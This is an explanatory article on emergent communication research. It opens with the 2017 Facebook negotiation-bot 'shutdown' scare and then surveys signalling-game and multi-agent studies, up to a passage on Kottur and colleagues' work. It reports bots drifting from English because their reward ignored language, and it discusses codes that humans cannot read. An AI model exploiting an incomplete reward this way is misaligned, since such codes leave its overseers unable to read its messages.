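# Emergent communication research and the 2017 Facebook chatbot scare

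## The 2017 negotiation bots and the researchers' reply

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the codes agents develop when a task rewards them for sharing information. An agent, in this field, is a program that observes something, acts, and can learn from the results; sending a message counts as an action. A code, also called a protocol or an emergent language, is a mapping between messages and meanings that agents share. It forms during training, without anyone writing it in advance, because agents that use a message in the same way do better at the task than agents that don't.

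In the summer of 2017, dozens of outlets reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language. The researchers who had built the chatbots replied that nobody had shut anything down in alarm, and that people in their field had long known that agents invent codes.

### A game about books, hats and balls

The chatbots came from Facebook AI Research (FAIR). In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) set out to build programs that could negotiate in ordinary English, and they designed a small bargaining game to do it. Two players see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player also gets a private list of what the items are worth, and on each list the whole pool adds up to 10 points. The players exchange messages until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each player then separately enters the division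 it thinks they agreed on, and if the two entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both also score zero.

The lists always differ so that the players cannot both get 10. In one game from the paper, a person and a bot had to divide one book, one hat and three balls. For the person, the book was worth 3 points, the hat 1 and each ball 2. For the bot, the book was worth 6, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The bot got the book and the hat, for the full 10 points, and the person got the balls, for 6. Neither side could see the other's list, so to score well, each had to work out from the messages what the other wanted.

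To teach a model to play, the team hired people through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 5,808 negotiations between them. They then trained the model to imitate these conversations, a method called supervised learning. The resulting bots wrote fluent English but bargained poorly, because they were too ready to compromise. So the team added reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that led to a higher reward become more likely. The reward here was the points a bot won in the deal. A bot needs a great many negotiations to learn this way, and the team had it practise on another bot instead of on people, an arrangement called self-play.

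In some of these runs both bots learned at once, and their messages moved away from English. Lewis and colleagues mention this in only one sentence of the paper, where they explain that they kept the partner bot fixed because updating both "led to divergence from human language". Facebook's blog post announcing the work added that the divergence came "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating", and the press coverage of the next seven weeks grew out of that phrase.

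### From the blog post to the headlines

FAIR published the post on 14 June 2017. The first report, *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), from the news agency AFP, presented the work as a step towards digital assistants that can bargain. Within two days, Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic had picked out what she called a "buried line" about the bots' own language, in an article that Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) shared with some delight. The Next Web published *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) on 19 June. The claim that the bots had made up a language was therefore circulating more than a month before the scare, and at first it mostly caused wonder.

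LaFrance printed a sample of the bots' talk on 20 June, in an article that survives in a Nextgov reprint, *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). A bot named Bob opens with "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. The other, Alice, answers "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me". Over the twelve lines, Bob varies the number of times he repeats "i", while Alice's line hardly changes. The negotiation seemed to LaFrance to be going nowhere, but a spokesperson for the laboratory told her that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal. That is weak evidence that the strings meant something, since two bots could also settle on the same division out of habit, regardless of their messages.

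The same day, the linguist Mark Liberman considered whether the bots' output was a language in the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to* (2017). He did not object to calling it one in the loose sense, as in "machine language". But he doubted that it had the word, phrase and sentence structure of a human language, and he offered to bet a substantial sum that nothing directly descended from it would exist in ten years.

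The version that spread most widely appeared on 14 July in Co.Design, a design and technology site, where Mark Wilson's headline asked whether to stop AI from inventing languages people can't understand. Snopes, the fact-checking site, later quoted the article at length. Wilson gave the exchange in a slightly different form ("I can can I I everything else") and quoted Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the FAIR paper, who explained that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". Batra also suggested how such talk might work: if a bot says "the" five times, its partner could take that as a request for five copies of an item. He meant this as an illustration, not as a translation of any line in the printed sample.

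Wilson's article made the bots sound formidable, though it was not a horror story. He wrote that they might be "the most sophisticated negotiation software on the planet". FAIR's results hardly support this, since its highest-scoring bot reached a deal in only 57% of its negotiations with people, while pairs of people reached one in 80% of theirs. Wilson's account of how the researchers noticed the new language also included a phrase that later writers could build on, "Then they stopped it." Slashdot's summary of the article, *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, repeats that account, including the phrase.

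Meanwhile, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had begun to quarrel about AI. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017), a timeline for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, covers both the quarrel and the chatbot story. On 15 July Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. On 24 July Zuckerberg called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". The quarrel was unrelated to Bob and Alice, but it gave editors a reason to run a story about Facebook's AI getting out of hand. Thubron, in *Facebook shuts down AI system after it invents own language*, explicitly connected the two, writing that the incident appeared to suggest that Musk could have a point.

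The shutdown stories peaked between 30 July and 1 August. The technology site BGR ran the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language", which Quartz cited as an example of these stories. The Independent described the robots as "shut down after they start talking to each other in their own language". The International Business Times asked whether humans had just created Frankenstein. According to Gizmodo Australia, one British tabloid quoted a robotics professor as saying that similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reported that the Mirror, the Sun and the Telegraph had run similar stories by Tuesday 1 August.

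Many of these writers were copying one another. Sneha traced the Indian coverage to the wire agency IANS, then to a Tech Times report of 30 July, and finally to an Inquisitr story of 29 July. The Inquisitr writer had taken the strange dialogue from Co.Design and paired it with the plot of *The Terminator*. IANS wrongly placed the incident a few days after the Musk and Zuckerberg dispute. FAIR had described both the drift and its remedy on 14 June, a month before Musk's speech. Sometimes the same article contained both the error and its correction. Global News' *Facebook pulls plug on AI bots after they start inventing their own language* explains further down that the researchers acted because they wanted bots that could talk to people, not because they feared a plot.

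### The reply

Batra came home from a conference to find his feeds full of doomsday articles, and he answered them in a Facebook post on 31 July. He called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" (quoted in Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*, 2017) and declined to link to any of it. Mike Lewis, the FAIR paper's first author, sent a statement to Snopes. The two replies and the fact-checkers' additions contain several claims that need different kinds of support.

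The researchers denied that there had been a shutdown. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis wrote. Batra argued that changing the parameters of an experiment is different from unplugging an AI; otherwise every researcher would be shutting down AI "every time they kill a job on a machine", as The Next Web's *Facebook's AI creating its own language is nothing to be afraid of* (2017) quotes him. Lewis did say that the bots weren't using English words as people do, "so we stopped those experiments", and that the team used other techniques to get the behaviour it wanted. "Shutdown" is therefore accurate only for a few training runs. When BOOM asked Wilson, he said that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, and was unsure whether that meant shutting them down for a moment ("I mean, probably?").

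Some rebuttals confused matters by giving explanations that don't match Lewis's. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) conceded that Facebook had ended the project, because the AI was "too dumb". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* attributed the gibberish to a software bug that the researchers had fixed. Lewis explained that in the early runs the team rewarded the bots for achieving their goal but not for using good English, so the program worked as written but the reward was incomplete. The June paper supports him better than any statement made in August could, because it already describes the changed set-up and reports results from it, and the researchers wrote it before there was a scare to respond to.

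Lewis had told Co.Design that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", and the same paper supports this. Its main test pitted the bots against people on Mechanical Turk, where a private code would have been useless. Those people believed they were dealing with other humans, and few seemed to notice otherwise. Lewis complained to Snopes that the coverage had buried the actual advance, a technique that has a bot simulate possible continuations of a conversation before it picks its next message. Bots that only imitated people averaged 4.7 points to their human opponents' 5.8. With the simulations added, the bots averaged 5.2 to their opponents' 5.4.

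Sneha added that the bots were part of a research project and that Facebook had never offered them to its users, which many news stories had left out. The bots could do nothing except discuss how to divide books, hats and balls, which limits what they could have done to anyone. This point does not apply to systems that companies do put to use.

The researchers' remaining claim, that such behaviour was already familiar in their field, is the hardest for a general reader to check. Batra wrote that AI agents inventing their own language might sound alarming to outsiders but was "a well-established sub-field of AI, with publications dating back decades". Lewis called the bots' behaviour neither important nor particularly surprising, and mentioned "a number of papers from other research groups" on making AIs invent simple languages. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and an intern at OpenAI, told The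 Register that it was a "very general phenomenon" and nothing to worry about.

### The papers behind the claim

The passages of Batra's post that The Next Web, Business Standard and The Logical Indian reproduced don't list the publications he meant, and Lewis's statement names none either. Journalists supplied the examples. Sneha pointed to a March 2017 paper by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel on software agents that develop a language in a simulated world. The Register mentioned OpenAI agents that signalled in "a kind-of Morse code", but gave no title. The Logical Indian also cited work at OpenAI and added Google's translation software, which is a poor example because the Google finding concerned how one network encodes sentences internally, and involved no second agent that had to understand a message.

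The best list of other bots that invented languages is in FAIR's own paper. In their review of related work, Lewis and colleagues note that others have used reinforcement learning to let agents "invent new languages", and they cite two papers, one by Mordatch and Abbeel and the other, also from 2017, by Abhishek Das and colleagues, including Batra. LaFrance's June article in The Atlantic had described what appear to be the same two papers, so its readers could have learned six weeks before the scare that Facebook's bots were not the only ones. Mordatch and Abbeel's paper was still the standard example nine years later, when Kahn (2026) returned to the episode and to Batra in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. Batra thought people were once again reading intentions into bots.

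The citation is good evidence that the FAIR team knew of such behaviour beforehand and had said so in print. It is no evidence for "decades", since both papers were only a few months old. The rebuttals also did not mention that Bob and Alice had started with English and drifted away from it, whereas Lewis spoke of methods for making AIs invent languages "from scratch".

Snopes asked Lewis whether he saw anything inherently dangerous in AI systems developing their own languages. He said no, because such systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". Yet Bob and Alice had drifted while pursuing the goal people had given them. Whether his reassurance holds therefore depends on whether agents in earlier research had done the same thing as Facebook's bots and, if so, whether researchers' familiarity with the behavior made it harmless.

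## How agents agree on a code with no language to start from

The usual explanation of how a code can arise without a language comes from the 1969 book *Convention* by the philosopher David Lewis (not to be confused with Mike Lewis of FAIR). Lewis wanted to show that words mean what they do by convention, but he had to answer the objection that people would have needed a language to agree on the first convention. He replied that two parties can settle on a convention without discussing it if they face the same problem often enough and both gain from solving it.

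### One lantern or two

Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, retell Lewis's best-known example, from Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Revere has to prepare the defence but can see only the church's belfry. The sexton hangs one lantern there if the British are coming by land and two if by sea.

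In a signalling game like this one, a sender knows something that a receiver needs, and both gain if the message gets it across. If the sexton and Revere both take one lantern to mean land and two to mean sea, they succeed every time, and the opposite code works just as well. If they use different codes, the defence is always in the wrong place. If Revere ignores the lanterns and guesses, he is right half the time, provided the two routes are equally likely.

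The choice between the two good codes is arbitrary, since nothing about a single lantern suits it to land rather than sea. Once a pair has a code, neither gains by changing it alone, a state game theorists call an equilibrium. Ignoring the signal can be an equilibrium too. Revere gains nothing by looking at the lanterns if the sexton hangs them at random, and the sexton has no reason to hang them carefully if Revere never looks.

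### How a lucky guess becomes a convention

In the story, the two men have a plan beforehand. *Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, studies players who have no plan and learn only from their successes, a very simple form of reinforcement learning. In the lantern version, the sender has two urns, one for land and one for sea, and each holds a ball marked "one lantern" and a ball marked "two lanterns". The receiver also has two urns, one for each signal, and each holds a "land" ball and a "sea" ball. In every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the actual route and sends that signal. The receiver draws from the urn for that signal and prepares that defence. Both players then return their balls, and if the defence matches the route, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

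Four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Route | Signal | Defence | Result | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 50% |
| 1 | land | one lantern | land | success | 51% |
| 2 | sea | one lantern | land | failure | 51% |
| 3 | sea | two lanterns | sea | success | 56% |
| 4 | land | one lantern | land | success | 59% |

The first success raises the pair's average chance of success only slightly, to 51%. If the next attack comes by land, the sender now hangs one lantern with probability 2/3, and the receiver reads one lantern as land with probability 2/3. Including the case where the sender hangs two lanterns and the receiver guesses land, their chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 61%. But if the attack comes by sea, the chance has fallen to 42%, because the receiver has begun to associate one lantern with land. The average improves more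 once successes with two lanterns and the sea reinforce the same code. After ten successes for each of these two pairings, and none for any other, 11 of the 12 balls in every urn favour that code, and the pair succeeds 85% of the time.

If the first success had paired two lanterns with land, the same process would have favoured the opposite code. Argiento and colleagues proved that in this game the share of successes approaches 100% with probability 1, and that each of the two codes wins with probability 1/2. Their proof follows a quantity Q, which they compute from the shares of the different balls in the sender's urns:

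Q = (land, one lantern) × (sea, two lanterns) − (land, two lanterns) × (sea, one lantern)

Q starts at zero. After the first round in the table, it is 2/5 × 1/5 − 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/25. Q tends to rise when it is above zero and fall when it is below, until one code has taken over. The players don't stay stuck ignoring each other because any chance tilt towards one code tends to grow. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, measures the outcome in bits. Each signal carries no information at the start and ends up carrying one bit, which is enough to decide between two equally likely states.

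The guarantee covers only this smallest game. With three states and three signals, simulations by Argiento and colleagues sometimes ended in a poorer code, in which one signal stood for two states and the other two signals both stood for the third. Barrett (2006) also found that learners could get stuck in such codes once there were more than two states, though less often if failures counted against a choice. Even with two states, if one is more likely than the other, the receiver may learn to ignore the signal and always act as if the more likely state had occurred.

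The urn players don't quite have a convention by Lewis's definition, which requires people to follow a regularity because they expect others to follow it, since urns can't form expectations. Lepore and Stone mention honeybees, whose dances tell other bees where to find nectar. The dances may be innate, in which case they aren't conventions in Lewis's sense either. Learning programs, like people, could have settled on the opposite code, but they don't need beliefs about each other to settle on one.

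### Robots that named shapes

Batra had spoken of AI publications "dating back decades". The work of Luc Steels, an AI researcher in Brussels and Paris, is a better test of that claim than Lewis's book, which appeared 48 years before the chatbot scare but has no AI agents in it. In *The Talking Heads experiment* (2015), most of which dates from 1999, Steels traces his work on language to the summer of 1995, when it occurred to him that robots might need a language of their own to become more intelligent. A 1997 paper, *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents*, describes physical robots playing "the naming game", in which a speaker uses words to identify an object for a hearer. At first, the robots could point to get the language started.

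The Talking Heads were pairs of cameras that faced a whiteboard covered with coloured shapes. The agents were programs that travelled over the internet between sites in Paris, Brussels and Antwerp and took turns controlling the cameras. In each game, the speaker picked a shape and looked for a property that set it apart from the others, such as being far to the left. It then sent a word for that property, making one up from random syllables if it had no suitable word. The hearer pointed its camera at the shape it guessed the speaker had picked. If the guess was wrong, the speaker pointed to the right shape.

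Each agent kept a score for every pairing of a word with a meaning. In a 2003 review, *Evolving grounded communication for robots*, Steels explains that a success raised the pairing's score and lowered the scores of rival words for the same meaning, while a failure lowered the pairing's score. Agents preferred the words with the highest scores, so a word that did slightly better than its rivals was used more and had more successes, until most of its rivals fell out of use.

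The first run lasted four months in 1999. Just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games, and their success rate mostly stayed between 70 and 80% over the first half. They created 8,000 words for 500 concepts, but many soon disappeared. About 100 words formed a core vocabulary, and eight made up about 80% of all use. Four of the eight were for positions: "gorewa" (top), "down" (bottom), "wogglesplat" (left) and "sesubipu" (right). The others were "rouge" (red), "kazozo" (green), "wegirira" (blue) and "empty" (light).

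Some of these words are English or French because members of the public could log in and teach words to their agents. People couldn't see which meaning an agent had attached to a word, so the agents didn't always use it as intended. Three days after the launch, Steels noticed that "green" apparently meant red, and he began teaching his own agents "rouge" instead.

The launch also showed, by accident, how much the process depends on feedback. In the first days the agents did badly and their vocabulary broke down. The team then found that the program was not telling hearers which shape the speaker had meant. After they fixed this, a successful vocabulary formed quickly. They had also simplified the scenes and fixed other faults, so the repair may not have been the only cause.

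By 2017, Steels had been publishing on agents that make up words for about twenty years, so Batra's "decades" is only just fair. Steels's 2003 review warned that robots' languages might express meanings "irrelevant or even inaccessible to human beings". But his team wanted its agents to invent a vocabulary, so it gave them procedures for coining and scoring words. Facebook's bots had no such procedures, and their makers wanted them to speak English.

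### Language models that settle on a letter

The naming game also works with large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tried it with groups of 24 agents, each group running on a single model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a "name" from the same ten letters. Both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's instructions listed its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points won or lost. The instructions didn't mention that there was a larger group, and nothing rewarded the group for reaching a consensus.

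Every group nevertheless settled on a single letter. Three of the four models (Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old by now) did so by about round 15, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached a consensus, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters.

The choice of letter was less arbitrary than in Lewis's game. When groups could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it. But groups favoured certain letters even when their members had no measurable preference at the start. In a version with just two letters, Ashery and colleagues traced this to the agents' memories. After a mixed run of successes and failures, agents leaned towards one letter more strongly than they leaned towards the other after the same run with the letters swapped. A few agents that always used a different letter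 could also convert the whole group, though how many it took depended on the model and on which letter they had to displace.

These letters didn't stand for anything, and the agents chose them from a list instead of coining words. Their problem was like agreeing on which side of the road to drive on, so the experiment shows that agents can settle on the same letter, but not that they can give it a meaning. It also shows that language models can form a convention without further training, using only a short record of recent interactions.

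### Two photographs and one symbol

Steels had built the word-learning procedures by hand. By 2016 researchers were instead using neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers that training adjusts. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained two such networks on a referential game, a signalling game in which the receiver must use the message to pick out one object or image. They did this work at FAIR, so Facebook's laboratory was studying invented codes before the negotiation bots existed.

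The game used photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round, the sender and the receiver saw the same two photographs, always of different kinds of object, but only the sender knew which one was the target. It sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver chose a photograph. Both got a reward of 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The symbols meant nothing at the start, and the reward was the only guidance the agents got. Another network, already trained to recognise objects, had turned each photograph into a list of numbers for the agents to use, so they didn't have to learn to interpret raw images.

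After training, the agents succeeded in 99 or 100% of games in every version, but their codes varied a great deal. Lazaridou and colleagues' "agnostic" sender, a general-purpose network, used only two symbols even when it had 100 to choose from. Their "informed" sender, whose structure led it to compare the two images feature by feature, used up to 58 of the 100.

To test whether the symbols matched human categories, the researchers grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each, then compared the groups with 20 categories such as mammals and weapons. They measured purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. Purity would be 100% if every group contained objects from only one category. The code with 58 symbols scored 46%, compared with 19% for randomly shuffled symbols. The codes with two symbols scored around 20%, also above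 chance, though two symbols are too few to separate 20 categories.

The two symbols seemed to divide the objects roughly into living and non-living things, but to reach 99% success they must have meant something closer to "the more animal-like of the two". If they had simply meant "living" and "not living", they would have been useless whenever both photographs belonged to the same category, as at least about half of random pairs must. The receiver would have had to guess in those games, and the success rate could not have gone much above 75%. The comparative code is efficient for this game, but nobody could use it to describe a single photograph.

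Lazaridou and colleagues tried two ways of bringing the code closer to human language. First, they showed the agents different photographs of the same kinds of object, so that the sender might see a Chihuahua where the receiver saw a Boston terrier. The agents still succeeded in 92 to 100% of games, but purity rose only slightly. Second, they had the sender alternate between playing the game and learning the usual names of objects from labelled images (supervised learning). This raised purity much more, to 70%, and the agents still reached full success, with the sender using 88 symbols. When the sender had studied the target object's name, it sent exactly that name 47% of the time, against a chance level of 1%.

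The researchers also tested this code on people. They trained the agents on a new set of photographs, few of which showed anything the sender had learned to name, and replaced each symbol with the matching English word. People who saw two images and the word picked the right image 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some words worked by association, as when all ten people who saw "dolphin" chose the picture of a stretch of sea. Still, the test included only pairs that the trained receiver had got right, so people chose the wrong image about a third of the time when the receiver had chosen correctly.

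### Messages about noise

Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that, even without labels, the agents' symbols seemed to capture general properties of objects and not just low-level visual ones. Two years later, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found otherwise in *How agents see things*. Both worked at FAIR, and Baroni had co-written the earlier paper. They rebuilt the informed sender and its receiver and examined how the agents represented the photographs internally.

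They first checked whether images that were similar for one agent were also similar for the other. After successful training the agents agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but their correlation with the original image data was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados, much alike in the original data, had become quite different for the agents. A cabin in a field and a telephone had become nearly identical.

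Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise, which contains no recognisable objects. Agents trained on identical photographs still succeeded 95% of the time. Agents trained on different photographs of the same kinds of object, which should have forced them to learn concepts, succeeded 87% of the time, slightly more than the 83% they scored in the game they had trained for. When the researchers swapped which of two noise images was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The agents were apparently comparing low-level features of the two images, and did not need a concept such as "cat".

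The purity scores can be correct without showing that the agents had human categories. Photographs of similar objects tend to share low-level features, so a code built on those features will partly match human categories anyway. Bouchacourt and Baroni did not repeat the version with image labelling, in which the sender had to learn the names of objects as a separate task, so its results stand.

The unlabelled agents shared a code in Lewis's sense, since the symbols were arbitrary and both sides used them in the same way, but "language" is a generous word for it. Each message was a single symbol that helped to choose between two images. Its nearest English translation would be something like "the one with more of this", where "this" is a mixture of visual features that has no name. People can't read such a code, and even the researchers found it hard, but that doesn't mean it is sophisticated.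 The agents' success rate didn't show what the symbols meant, and the comparison with human categories was misleading until a test with noise exposed the mistake.

Longer messages would not be enough to turn such a code into a language. Freeborn points out that in standard signalling games, a receiver that gets a two-part message learns what the combination means but not what each part means, so if it loses one part, it gets no information from the other.

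## Codes learned for joint tasks

In the games described so far, agents used each message to make a single choice. Many joint tasks are harder because agents have to act over several steps, and an early message may help only much later. From 2016, researchers trained neural networks on such tasks. FAIR's negotiation team cited two of the resulting papers, so they show how well researchers understood invented codes when the scare began.

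### Why a useful message may earn nothing

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) describes the main difficulty, which is that an agent that sends a useful message gets a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Early in training the receiver can't do that, so the sender gets no reward and becomes less likely to send the message again. In the lantern game, lucky guesses were common enough to start a code, but they are much rarer when agents have to coordinate over many steps.

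Even a very small game can have this problem. Suppose a sender and a receiver each see a random digit, 0 or 1. The sender transmits one bit, and the receiver then picks action 1 or action 2. Both get +1 if the two digits and the action number add up to an even number, and −1 otherwise. The right action depends on both digits, so until the pair has a code, each action is right half the time and earns 0 on average. The same is true of each message, so the sender has no reason to prefer one to the other.

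Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of training agents to communicate. In the first, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward will follow from each action and each message, and it usually picks the options with the highest estimates. RIAL treats sending a message as another action, and the sender learns how useful a message was only from the reward.

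The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), connects the agents' networks during training. To train a neural network, a computer calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would change its error. In DIAL, the sender's message enters the receiver's network as an ordinary number, so the computer can also calculate how changes in the sender's network would change the receiver's error. The sender gets a specific correction, for example that a slightly higher number would have reduced the receiver's error, rather than only a signal that the game went badly. In the game with two digits, this correction depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the corrections don't cancel out as the rewards do.

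After training, the agents can exchange only bits, so any message above zero becomes a 1 and any other becomes a 0. This could ruin a code that relied on small differences between numbers. Foerster and colleagues therefore added random noise to the messages during training. Only widely separated values can be told apart through the noise, and the messages formed two clusters that were easy to turn into bits. The team found the noise essential for successful training.

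DIAL requires access to the internals of both agents during training. This access is easy to get in a simulator, but nobody could train an agent this way with a human partner.

### Three prisoners and a light switch

The team tested both methods on a well-known riddle. Each day, a warden picks a prisoner at random, possibly one he has picked before, and takes him to a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner sees whether the switch is on or off and may change it. He may also announce that every prisoner has visited the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong.

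In the version for agents, a correct announcement earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a game without an announcement earns 0. A game with three prisoners lasts at most six days. Six random visits include all three prisoners only about 74% of the time, so even perfect play earns 0.74 on average. If the agents ignore the switch and the last day's visitor always makes the announcement, they average 0.48.

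Three months earlier, the same team had explained a code for this riddle in *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016). They trained three agents by trial and error and sampled 1,000 of their games. From these they built a decision tree, a kind of flowchart that leads from a prisoner's situation to his action. The tree showed that after day 2, "on" meant two prisoners had visited the room and "off" meant only one had.

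Suppose prisoner A visits on day 1 and prisoner B on day 2. B knows someone else came the day before, so he sets the switch to on. If A had come back on day 2, he would have set it to off. On day 3, A returns, finds the switch on and leaves it alone. On day 4, C visits for the first time. The switch is on, so two others have been there before him, and he makes the announcement. If C had found it off, he would have been only the second prisoner to visit and would have turned it on.

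The code needs no signal for "three", because the third visitor ends the game. But each prisoner has to remember whether he has visited before and keep track of the day. The decision tree that the team later built for a DIAL code distinguished the same two cases, one visitor so far or two. As the later paper words it, "on" means one visitor instead of two, but either assignment would work.

With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both learned to play perfectly within 5,000 games, whether each agent had its own network or all of them shared one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). DIAL with shared parameters learned fastest.

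The four-prisoner game lasts up to ten days and is much harder. On any day a prisoner is in his cell, in the room with the switch on, or in the room with the switch off, and Foerster and colleagues count four combinations of action and message he can choose from. Over ten days, a single prisoner has 4 to the power of 88,572 possible strategies. DIAL with shared parameters again did best, while RIAL without shared parameters did no better than agents that could not communicate. Sharing helps because all the agents use the same network to send and interpret messages, so they don't have to arrive at the same code separately.

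Four prisoners need three signals, because one, two or three of them may have visited before, but the switch has only two positions. In the earlier experiments, the agents typically used "on" for two visitors and "off" for three. The fourth prisoner always made the announcement when he arrived, but about 5% of the time a prisoner made it too early.

Foerster and colleagues also trained three agents with the switch disabled. They did about as well as agents with a working switch for roughly the first 3,500 games, then fell behind. This is good evidence that the signals carried information, and it shows when the agents with a working switch began to use them.

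DIAL had its clearest advantage over RIAL in a task that required agents to combine several messages. Two agents each saw a handwritten digit from 0 to 9, exchanged four one-bit messages, and then guessed each other's digit, with a reward only at the end. RIAL failed to learn the task, while the DIAL agents invented a binary code for the ten digits. The researchers could read the code by listing which bits an agent sent for each digit.

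### Agents that name landmarks

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018, first released in 2017) describes a flat simulated world in which coloured agents move among coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal, which may require another agent to do something. For example, the red agent's goal might be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark. All agents share the reward, but the blue agent can't see the red agent's goal.

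At every step, an agent can send one of 20 symbols to all the others or stay silent. The symbols have no meaning at the start. Each agent sees the world from its own randomly rotated point of view, so a code based on coordinates or words like "left" would not work. The agents have to identify landmarks by properties such as colour.

The researchers wanted a compositional code, one built from parts that keep their meaning when recombined, as "red" does in "red square" and "red circle", so they rewarded the agents for keeping the vocabulary small. Each use of a symbol adds log *p* to the reward, where *p* is roughly that symbol's share of all the symbols used so far. Using a symbol that accounts for half of all use lowers the reward by about 0.7, while using one that accounts for 1% lowers it by about 4.6, so common symbols become more common and rare ones tend to disappear. When the team instead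 capped the number of symbols at a lower level, training got stuck with different concepts sharing a symbol.

In a typical exchange between two agents, the green one sends "GOTO, GREEN" and the blue one sends "GOTO, BLUE", each directing the other to a landmark. Mordatch and Abbeel added these English labels after seeing how the agents used the symbols, and the labels make the exchange look more like speech than it was. But the agents did use the symbols consistently, with one for each landmark colour and one for each type of action. When the world contained more agents, new symbols appeared for the agents themselves. For example, "GOTO, RED, BLUE-AGENT" sent the blue agent to the red landmark.

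With two agents, the symbol for the action usually came first, because moving takes time. An agent that received "GOTO" set off towards the middle of all the landmarks and changed course when the symbol for the colour arrived. If there was only one landmark or one possible action, the agents never developed a symbol for it.

Rewards in this game are negative, so closer to zero is better. Without communication, the agents' best strategy was to go to the middle of the landmarks, which earned −0.920 in tests. When they could use symbols, they earned −0.392. Training rewards were similar, at −0.919 without symbols and −0.332 with them.

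Mordatch and Abbeel then took the symbols away and let the agents see one another. When agents could see where others were looking, one could point to a landmark by looking at it. When gaze was hidden, an agent moved to the landmark to guide its partner there. When the partner could neither see the other agent nor receive its symbols, the agent pushed it to the right place. The researchers had not rewarded pointing, guiding or pushing directly. The agents learned these behaviors, as they had learned to use symbols, because they got their partners to the landmarks.

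The experiment's design did much to make the code readable. Besides the reward for a small vocabulary, agents received one for predicting other agents' goals, which favoured clear messages. They also trained in many worlds, some so simple that a single symbol was enough, and could then reuse the symbols they learned there in harder ones.

### Codes that worked but made no sense

Batra's own research showed how much such design matters. *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur et al., March 2017), which Batra co-wrote, describes two agents that play a guessing game. The game has 64 objects, one for every combination of four shapes, four colours and four styles. A-BOT sees an object. Q-BOT doesn't see it and has to find out two of its properties, such as shape and colour, by exchanging symbols with A-BOT over two rounds.

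The agents developed a code in which Q-BOT sent X to ask about colour, Y for shape and Z for style. A-BOT answered X with 1 for purple and 4 for red. The agents used this kind of code only when A-BOT had few symbols. When it had 64 or more, A-BOT ignored the questions and used a separate symbol for each object.

When Das and colleagues moved on to real photographs, they first trained the bots on human conversations because they did not want them to "invent their own uninterpretable language". Batra's group had identified the problem, and a way to reduce it, three months before Facebook announced its negotiating bots.

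In June 2017, the month of that announcement, four of the same researchers published a closer study of the game, *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017). They trained new agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. An agent should be able to describe a new combination of familiar properties if its code is compositional, but not if it has memorised a separate message for each object.

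The researchers tried three versions, with increasingly tight restrictions:

| Q-BOT's symbols | A-BOT's symbols | A-BOT remembers the first round | Both properties right, familiar objects | Both properties right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

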